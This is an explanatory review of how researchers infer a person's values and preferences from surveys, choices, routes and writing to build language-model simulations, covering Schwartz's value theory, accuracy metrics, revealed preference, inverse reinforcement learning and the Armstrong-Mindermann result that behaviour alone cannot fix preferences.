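# Inferring a Person's Values from Their Behaviour and Writing in Order to Simulate Them

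## What is inferred about a person, and how a simulation is scored

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists try to infer what people value and prefer from what they say, write and do. Economists estimate preferences from purchases, and psychologists use questionnaires. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of evidence to large language models to build simulations, which are models meant to answer or choose as one particular person would. Many studies call them digital twins. Survey researchers would like to test questions on simulations before asking people, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions agents that could negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf.

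In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and politics. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate the participant, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, without showing it the participant's own answers. If a participant mentions being enrolled in school and never mentions a boss, for example, the model can answer a question about having a supervisor at work by reasoning that a full-time student probably has no job, and so probably has no supervisor.

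That prediction is sensible, but it does not draw on the person's values. The model needed only one fact about the person and some general knowledge about students. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer outright for about one in ten scored questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. So a simulation's success at predicting a person does not show that it has found what the person values.

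### Values, preferences, beliefs and traits

A value is something a person holds important across many situations, such as security, tradition or independence. A preference is a ranking of particular options, and it may or may not follow from a value. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, add beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. Personality traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes traits, which describe what people are like, from values, which concern what they find important. A shy man, for example, can value adventure. People also cite their values, but seldom their traits, to justify what they do.

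Suppose a nurse turns down a promotion in another city. The nurse clearly prefers the current job. The value behind that preference could be security, or care for elderly parents who live nearby. Or perhaps no deep value is involved, and the nurse just believes the other hospital is about to close.

Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of values in psychology. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. The theory includes ten values. People everywhere recognise all ten, but individuals rank them differently.

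| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
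| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

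Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so pursuing one tends to help with the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who chases novelty will find it harder to keep up old customs. Samples from 67 countries fit this arrangement. It can also be used to predict opinions. In the European Social Survey, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was lower among people who gave high priority to conformity and tradition, and higher among those who stressed universalism and hedonism, much as the circle would predict.

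Inferring a value from an opinion is much riskier than predicting an opinion from a value. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, warns that several values can lie behind any one opinion. Someone who names free speech as the country's most important goal may prize tolerance, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. An action such as churchgoing can likewise express tradition, conformity, security or benevolence.

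Schwartz's remedy is to ask about values more directly, but without naming them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people, each in a sentence or two. One likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way (self-direction); another wants to be rich and own expensive things (power). Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because people who start from themselves may think of many characteristics that the portrait doesn't mention. The version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey takes five or six minutes. Yun and colleagues used a longer version, with 57 portraits for 19 more narrowly defined values.

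Some respondents say that nearly everyone in the portraits is like them. To correct for this, researchers can subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. Someone who averages 5 and gives security a 6 then has the same security score, +1, as someone who averages 3 and gives it a 4. The corrected scores still show the order of the person's priorities, which is the theory's focus because most actions serve one value at the expense of another.

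The questionnaire measures a single person's values fairly roughly. It scores each value from a handful of portraits. When Israeli students completed both this questionnaire and Schwartz's older, more abstract one, the two scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). Any comparison of inferred values with such scores includes that noise. The questionnaire is also a self-report, a term for anything people say about themselves in surveys, interviews or written descriptions, so a simulation that matches it has matched the person's account of their values.

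### The evidence, and what its use assumes

Researchers draw on four main kinds of evidence, and each captures something different:

- Choices show which option a person took when others were available. Economists call a preference inferred in this way a revealed preference, in contrast to one that the person merely states.
- Writing, from essays to chat messages, captures what a person brings up unprompted and how strongly they put it.
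- Interviews and surveys collect self-reports. Surveys put the same questions to everyone, while interviews leave people room to explain what matters to them and why.
- Activity records, often called digital traces, are the logs that ordinary behaviour leaves behind, such as clicks, purchases, likes and messages. They capture what people do when no researcher is asking.

To copy a person's values from any of this, a researcher has to assume three things. One is that the record shows those values at all. It may not, because people are rarely conscious of their values when making everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would serve one value and harm another (Schwartz, 2022). A month of messages about lunch and train times may contain very few such conflicts.

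Simulation also assumes that a person's values stay stable long enough to be copied. A change in circumstances, or in the wording of a question, can easily be mistaken for a change in the person. Schwartz cites a study of a popular four-item survey that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists". Replacing the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, which could have happened without any change in their values.

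The last assumption is that when people do revise their values, they do so predictably. If they don't, a simulation goes out of date as soon as the person's values change. Steinert reports that when one value in Schwartz's circle becomes more important to a person, its neighbours usually do too, and the values opposite become less important. This pattern helps predict only how a person's other values will shift after one has changed. It is much harder to predict what will change a particular person's values, and when.

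### Scoring a single answer

Researchers score a simulation by comparing its answers with the person's own. The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of questions on which the two answers match. It suits questions whose options have no order, but it is crude on a seven-point scale because a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by six.

For ordered scales, researchers usually start from the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the simulated and the real answer. Some call it the mean absolute error. Peng and colleagues convert it into an accuracy score:

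accuracy = 1 − (MAD ÷ range of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6. If the person answers 5 and the simulation answers 6, the deviation is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Scores on this measure can look high even when a simulation uses no information about the person. A simulation scores 0 only if its answer and the person's are at opposite ends of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale, random guesses are off by a third of the range on average and score 0.67, while always choosing the midpoint scores 0.75. In Peng and colleagues' data, from 19 studies on a wide range of topics, random answers scored 0.629.

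### Telling people apart

An invented example shows how misleading accuracy can be. Ana, Ben and Chloe rate from 1 to 7 how important three things are to them. A "uniform" simulation predicts the group's average answer to each question for all three people. A "shifted" simulation predicts each person's answers exactly one point too low.

| How important is... | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Uniform simulation (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Shifted simulation (Ana, Ben, Chloe) |
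|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helping people close to me | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| living somewhere safe | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| being rich | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

The uniform simulation is exactly right in three of the nine cells and one point off in the other six. Its MAD is 6/9, or 0.67, which gives an accuracy of 0.89. The shifted simulation is exactly right in none of them and has an accuracy of 0.83. The uniform simulation therefore scores higher on exact agreement and accuracy, and it also reproduces the group's average on every question. But it does not show who cares most for money (Ben) or for safety (Chloe), while the shifted simulation gets all of those comparisons right.

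Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can expose the uniform simulation, but the result depends on how researchers compute it. They can correlate answers to one question across people, which tests whether the people who gave higher answers also have simulations that gave higher answers. The shifted simulation scores 1 on all three questions. The uniform simulation's correlation is undefined because its answers do not vary, and Peng and colleagues enter a 0 in such cases.

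Alternatively, researchers can take one person and correlate across questions, which tests whether the simulation gives higher ratings to the things that person rates more highly. By this measure the uniform simulation scores 0.89 for Ana, 0.98 for Ben and 0.84 for Chloe, even though it has no information specific to any of them. The scores are high because all three people rate being rich lowest, and it is also lowest in the average ratings.

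Research on how well people judge one another uses both versions. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls them trait accuracy (across people) and profile accuracy (within one person). Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both for language-model simulations and found that the within-person correlation was consistently higher. Readers should therefore check which one a paper means when it reports only a "correlation". Peng and colleagues argue for correlating across people because social scientists mostly want to know, for example, who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

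For someone who wants a stand-in for one individual, the order of that person's priorities also matters. Scoring this requires first removing what the person shares with the average person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* distinguishes normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people in general are like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing how this person differs from the norm. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* isolates the distinctive part by expressing every score as a distance above or below the group's average. In the table, this changes Ana's answers to +1, −1 and 0 and the uniform simulation's to 0, 0 and 0, so the simulation no longer appears to capture anything distinctive about her.

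Correlation ignores whether answers are too high or too low overall, so the shifted simulation correlates perfectly even though every answer is wrong. In real data, too, correlation can change much more than accuracy. Peng and colleagues picked an unusually sharp case, a question about feeling a lack of control. Adding detailed personal information to a simulation raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

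Two further checks detect simulations that pull everyone towards the middle. Researchers can divide the spread (standard deviation) of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. This ratio is 0 for the uniform simulation and 1 for the shifted one. Zhang and Ma also plot the error (simulated answer minus real answer) against the real answer and measure the slope. The slope is −1 for the uniform simulation, because each extra point in the person's answer lowers the error by a point. It is 0 for the shifted simulation, because the error is the same for everyone.

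### Retest agreement and baselines

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. When Park and colleagues resurveyed their participants two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers. This retest agreement is the usual benchmark for a simulation, and some studies divide the simulation's accuracy by it to get a relative accuracy.

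A simulation can score higher than a person's retest agreement, though. If a person answers "yes" to a question four times in five, at random, two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always answers "yes" matches them 80% of the time.

Spearman's correction, a related adjustment for correlations, estimates how strong the correlation would be if neither side's answers were noisy. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities. Each side's reliability is the correlation between its answers and its own repeat answers. With an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected figure is about 0.71. Because this figure assumes noise-free answers, it overstates how closely the simulation will match the answers people actually give.

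Baselines show how accurate a method can be without information about the individual. On Park and colleagues' survey questions, random guessing got 35% of answers right, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer got 59.3%. People's own consistency was 79.5%, about 20 percentage points higher than the most-common-answer baseline. This gap is easy to miss when results are reported as relative accuracy, which divides a method's accuracy by people's own consistency, because the same baseline then scores 75%.

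Language models need their own baselines because their training already gives them a great deal of general knowledge about how people answer questions. Peng and colleagues ran the same model with an "empty persona", meaning no information about the person, and its accuracy was 0.734. A demographic simulation, which receives only facts such as age, sex, income and party, had an accuracy of 0.746 in the same studies, but its correlation with real answers across people was only 0.145. On Park and colleagues' survey, a demographic simulation reached 60.4% exact agreement. If a simulation built from someone's interviews or messages does no better than these figures, the personal material has added nothing beyond what a few demographic facts provide.

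## Estimating preferences from choices

In the 1930s economists explained purchases using utility, a number for how good each option is for a person, although most of them thought nobody could measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to derive economists' predictions about demand from observable choices alone, without utility, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). His approach became revealed preference theory. Its simplest rule, the weak axiom, is that someone who picks X over Y on one occasion should not pick Y over X on another.

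### When choices are consistent

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on fruit, and the prices change between the first week and the second.

| | Cost of basket A (2 apples, 4 oranges) | Cost of basket B (4 apples, 2 oranges) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples £1, oranges £2 | £10 | £8 | A |
| Week 2: apples £2, oranges £1 | £8 | £10 | B |

In week 1 the shopper bought A, although B would have left £2 for more fruit. If the shopper always prefers more fruit, they must strictly prefer A to B. In week 2 they bought B, although A would have left £2, so they must also strictly prefer B to A. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

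A longer record can contain a longer loop, in which purchases rank A above B, B above C and C above A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added an axiom that excludes such loops, and showed that it has all the implications for demand that utility theory has. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain the test in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A purchased basket is "revealed preferred" to any basket that cost no more at the time, and "strictly revealed preferred" to any that cost less. The purchases pass if no chain of revealed preferences leads from a basket back to itself with a strict preference along the way. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Afriat proved that if the purchases pass, some well-behaved utility function makes each of them the best the shopper could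 afford.

The proof also shows how to build the function. For each week t, find a number u_t for the utility of the basket bought and a positive number λ_t for the utility of an extra pound. For every pair of weeks s and t, the numbers must satisfy:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices)

For the fruit shopper, week 1 requires u_B ≤ u_A − 2λ₁, and week 2 requires u_A ≤ u_B − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, a computer can find them easily. The right-hand side then gives a utility for any basket, even one the shopper has never bought. That utility is the smallest value the right-hand side takes across the weeks when the new basket replaces basket s. Economists now routinely fit utility functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices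 among other options, so a fitted function is a simple simulation of the shopper.

Passing the test usually doesn't identify a single utility function, because many different ones fit the same purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which describes a person who is indifferent between everything, fits any purchases. Excluding it requires an added assumption, such as that more is better. Some records also can't fail the test. If prices stay the same while the shopper's budget grows, every later basket was unaffordable earlier, so no contradiction can arise whatever the shopper buys.

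### What else a choice can reflect

Consistent choices also do not reveal a person's motives. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) observed that an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all appear to maximise their own utility if they choose consistently. He argued that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, and that the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

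Another motive is what Sen calls commitment, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list alongside self-interest and sympathy. Someone who gives to a flood appeal because the pictures upset them acts from sympathy, and will feel better for giving. A person who acts from commitment chooses an outcome that they do not subjectively prefer (*Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). A donor who would rather keep the money, and would not feel bad about keeping it, may still give because it seems right. Both donors' bank statements look the same, but if the pictures disappear from the news, the first donor may stop giving while the second carries on.

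Social norms can make a person with steady preferences fail the consistency test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who would like some fruit. She politely takes nothing if the basket holds only one apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. Erna therefore chooses taking nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over taking nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom, though her manners and her liking for apples are the same in both. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Inferring a person's values from their choices therefore requires some prior knowledge of those values.

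One fix is to describe the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple" count as different options. Beck discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, before an important meeting. The two choices are consistent if "tea before an important meeting" is a separate option. But the finer the descriptions, the less often any option recurs, and if none recurs, the record can't fail the test and is little help in predicting the next choice.

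Habit also makes preferences harder to infer from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that food preferences seem to come partly from habituation. Someone who has bought the same cereal for ten years may have compared it with the others only once. Sen notes that when choices conflict over time, it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. The fruit shopper, for example, may no longer like oranges.

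Choices also depend on beliefs. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would probably predict Sam's later food choices badly. Some economists reply that by "preference" they mean only a pattern in choices, and make no claim about the mind. Beck answers that extending the pattern to a new situation can still require knowing what the person believes.

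### Allowing for error

A strict consistency test is also too harsh on ordinary carelessness, because one odd purchase can rule out every utility function. Many models therefore assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. For two options, the usual formula is:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (U(A) − U(B))))

U is the person's utility for an option, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When b is 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they come closer to never making a mistake. If A's utility is higher by 1 unit, they pick it 73% of the time when b is 1 and 95% of the time when b is 3.

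The result depends only on b multiplied by the gap in utility, so a careful person with a mild preference (b = 3, gap = 1) chooses exactly like a careless person with a strong one (b = 1, gap = 3).

Two other well-known models lead to the same formula. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank sports teams from match results, gives each option a positive strength s. The chance that A beats B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Setting each strength to exp(b × U) turns this into the formula above. In a random utility model, the person always picks the option with the higher utility, but part of that utility varies at random from one occasion to the next. If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular lopsided bell curve, the result is the same formula, with a larger b meaning less variation. So a person who picks A 73% of the time may choose B by mistake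 the rest of the time, or may prefer B on those occasions. The forecast is the same either way, but a claim about what the person wants depends on which explanation is right.

Researchers have fitted models of this family to many kinds of choice, including judgements about who should receive a donor kidney. In the standard extension to three or more options, adding an option never changes the relative probabilities of choosing the others. Erna's choices break this rule whenever an orange is added, and the model would treat the effect of her manners as error.

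The assumed value of b can matter as much as the choices. Suppose a researcher starts with two equally likely hypotheses: a person values a better-paid job 1 unit more than a freer one, or 1 unit less. The researcher then sees the person choose the better-paid job twice and the freer one once.

With b = 1, this record has a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.144, under the pay hypothesis and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.053, under the freedom hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of the pay hypothesis from 50% to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or 73%. The probability that the person chooses pay next time is 61%, which is the sum of the probability that they prefer pay and choose it (0.73 × 0.73) and the probability that they prefer freedom but choose pay in error (0.27 × 0.27).

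| | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better option | 73% | 95% |
| Pay hypothesis after the three choices | 73% | 95% |
| Forecast that the next choice is pay | 61% | 91% |

The first two rows match because one choice of pay cancels out the choice of freedom, leaving the evidence of a single choice. Both columns use the same three choices, so the forecast goes from cautious to confident only because the assumed noise differs.

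Researchers can also estimate b, but not very well from three choices. These three favour b = 1 over b = 3 by about four to one, since a person with b = 3 would rarely pick the worse job. A researcher who initially thought both values equally likely would forecast a 66% chance of the person choosing pay. With hundreds of choices, the forecast would become quite reliable. If the person kept choosing pay two-thirds of the time, b times the gap would be about 0.69. But the researcher still could not tell whether the preference was weak (a small gap) or the person was careless (a low b).

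*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds, through mathematical analysis, that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, greater uncertainty makes their preferences easier to identify. For example, if a patient is almost certainly ill, nearly any doctor would operate, so the decision reveals little about the doctor's preferences. But a doctor who starts operating once the chance of illness reaches 20% is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless operation. The paper also shows that uncertain decisions can identify preferences exactly even when people do not decide optimally.

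### From single choices to whole routes

A drive across town involves dozens of choices, and each turn can be explained only by the turns that follow. To handle such sequences, computer scientists use a reward function, a formal statement of how good each outcome or action is for an agent. In reinforcement learning, a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer tries to infer the reward function from behaviour.

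Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The main difficulty they found is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases. They suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to break the tie, but it isn't evidence that the person has that reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead gave each candidate a probability, much as the researcher did with the two hypotheses about jobs.

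*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied noisy rationality to whole routes. In its model, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(its total reward). With only two routes, this is the formula above with b absorbed into the rewards. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The method adjusts the weights until the model's routes have the same average features as the routes people took. Many models could meet that condition, so the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route more than the condition requires.

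The researchers tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Prediction method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
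| Noisy choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noisy choice among whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assuming that drivers take the fastest route accounts for most of the accuracy, and the learned preferences add about six percentage points. The models in the last two rows differ in whether the randomness is in the choice at each junction or in the choice of a whole route. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them start along the same road. If the driver chooses at random at each junction, the separate route has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If the driver chooses at random among whole routes, each has a one-third chance.

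Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. But the model attaches its weights to turns and types of road, so it can show that drivers avoid certain turns but not whether they find those turns slow, dangerous or stressful. The weights also describe the 25 drivers as a group. The researchers suggest that observing one driver would be enough to personalise the recommendations, but they did not test this.

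### Errors that follow a pattern

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that a model can predict a person well and still fail to identify what the person values. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wants to quit. A model that allows only for random errors will infer that this person prefers to smoke, because it can't account for someone who repeatedly fails to do what they prefer.

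Evans and colleagues therefore infer people's errors and preferences together. Each hypothesis in their model specifies a person's utilities, beliefs, attitude to delay and the noise in their choices. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, they will prefer the $100. A "Naive" chooser does not foresee this reversal, while a "Sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

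In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The model infers that Alice is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the cafe, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts when she passes them. Beth, who is Sophisticated, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop. But if that route passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed.

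The researchers also gave the model three outings by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the cafe after Beth's detour. The model put the probability that this person prefers the cafe at 59%. A version without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. In the job example, which had the same two-to-one split, the inferred preference matched the majority of choices. Here the single choice of the cafe counts for more because the person went out of their way to make it. The estimate again depended on the assumed noise, rising above 59% when the researchers assumed from the start that high noise was less likely.

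To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same outings. Of 50 people who saw all three, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 59%, but with a margin of error of 7 points it is also compatible with an even split. In a separate experiment, 120 people saw earlier outings that suggested a liking for the cafe, then either Alice's route or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had seen no earlier outings, wrote their own explanations. For each route, the model's three leading types of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time-inconsistency.

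These experiments compare the model with human guesses about invented characters, so they can't show whether either gets a real person's preferences right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement. Allowing for more kinds of error also gives the same behaviour more possible explanations, which cannot all be told apart from behaviour alone.

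## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

Evans and colleagues could infer preferences from choices such as buying a doughnut or taking a detour only because they had first assumed what kinds of error people make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, a person's behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences.

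### Any values can fit any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into two parts. The reward function scores each action in each situation, here from −1 to 1. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases and lapses. "Behaviour" means what the person would do in every possible situation, and the researcher already knows all of it:

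planner(reward function) = behaviour

The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof needs only one example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Inferring a reward function from behaviour alone is like trying to find the first of two numbers when you know only that they add up to 10. The first number could be anything unless you have some information about the second.

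Suppose that every evening Leo sets an alarm for six and puts his running shoes by the door. Every morning he turns the alarm off and sleeps until eight. Most people would say he wants to run but can't face it at six. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit his behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Leo's reward function | Leo's planner | What would serve him best |
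|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Running is good | Plans sensibly at night, gives in to tiredness in the morning | Getting him out of bed |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Sets the alarm and sleeps in, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leaving him alone |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Making him do something else |

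The last two rows are mirror images of each other, and every explanation has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour. In the mirror image of the everyday explanation, Leo hates running, but his planner pursues the opposite of whatever he wants, with the usual lapse in the mornings. He still sets the alarm and still sleeps through his run.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to help. Suppose a friend can either drag Leo out for a run or let him sleep, and Leo's reward is 1 if the friend chooses correctly and −1 if not. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the actual one, so a wrong choice has a regret of 2. If the friend drags him out with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) if Leo wants to run and 2q if he wants to sleep. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The friend's safest policy is to toss a coin, because that makes both equal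 to 1 and so keeps the worst-case expected regret as low as possible.

The same reasoning works in general, because the regrets under a reward function and its opposite add up to the worst regret possible under either. Whatever the helper does, some reward function therefore gives a regret of at least half the worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong took this bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, and a referee for NIPS, the conference that published their work, saw little new in the bound. It also describes only the worst case. A friend who is 95% sure that Leo wants to run can drag him out with an expected regret of 0.1, although that 95% can't come from Leo's behaviour alone.

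### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that explains Leo's behaviour with a planner and a reward function can also generate that behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than that program. The indifferent one adds only a reward function that is always zero. The greedy one adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the behaviour program does, and a short loop to find the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy one is the greedy one with two minus signs added. The everyday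 explanation, in contrast, has to include which of Leo's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the everyday explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the steps that build the degenerate explanations add no more than a small constant, c, to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages can express these steps briefly. The NIPS referee objected that c might still be large. The number of programs within c of the shortest grows exponentially with c, so being "among the simplest" might not mean much. The referee still expected the central claim to hold.

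Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the everyday explanation is longer. They support this by pointing to how much detail an account of human error needs. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and settle what counts as an error, which people disagree about. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't show whether Leo wants to run or to avoid running, because those two explanations differ in length by only a couple of minus signs.

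An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* covers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one that gives Leo an indifferent planner on some days and a greedy one on others.

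### Predicting a choice and finding the value behind it

All these explanations predict that Leo will set his alarm tonight and sleep through his run tomorrow, so the theorem doesn't limit how accurately a simulation can predict him. It assumes a researcher who can already predict everything he does, and shows that this researcher still doesn't know what he wants.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory, because their predictions are the same. But someone who wants to act on Leo's preferences would do different things depending on which explanation of him they accept, as the last column of the table shows.

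*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, and so used to buy only small bags. Because the bags always get eaten, the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's eating correctly, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Similarly, a program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what a radiologist will say, including the mistakes, which may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. More data would improve both systems' predictions but wouldn't show which behaviour to disregard.

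The theorem matters for simulations when someone asks what Leo would choose if he were informed, unhurried or free of a bias. Researchers can create some of these conditions by giving Leo the facts about exercise and a week to think, and a good simulation might predict what he then decides. But that decision is more behaviour, and someone still has to judge whether it reflects his values better than his decision at six in the morning does. Nobody can observe Leo without any biases, so what a simulation predicts he would choose without them depends on what its makers count as a bias. A comment below the blog post describes two models that can fit the same behaviour. One might treat a person's coffee drinking as a mistake, while the other might treat never having tried heroin as the mistake, since people who try it tend to want more.

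Real records are also incomplete, whereas the theorem assumes complete knowledge of behaviour. A month of Leo's mornings doesn't show what he would do on holiday or after a health scare. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that predicting what an agent will do in a new situation from its past behaviour can fail even for an AI that has a known goal and pursues it without mistakes. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two different beliefs about how the treatments work fit everything observed so far, but they would lead the AI to choose different treatments for the new patients. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some of the agent's options. Likewise, a simulation of Leo could be right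 about his values and lapses but still fail in a new situation because it is wrong about his beliefs.

### Christiano's goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considers it far from solved.

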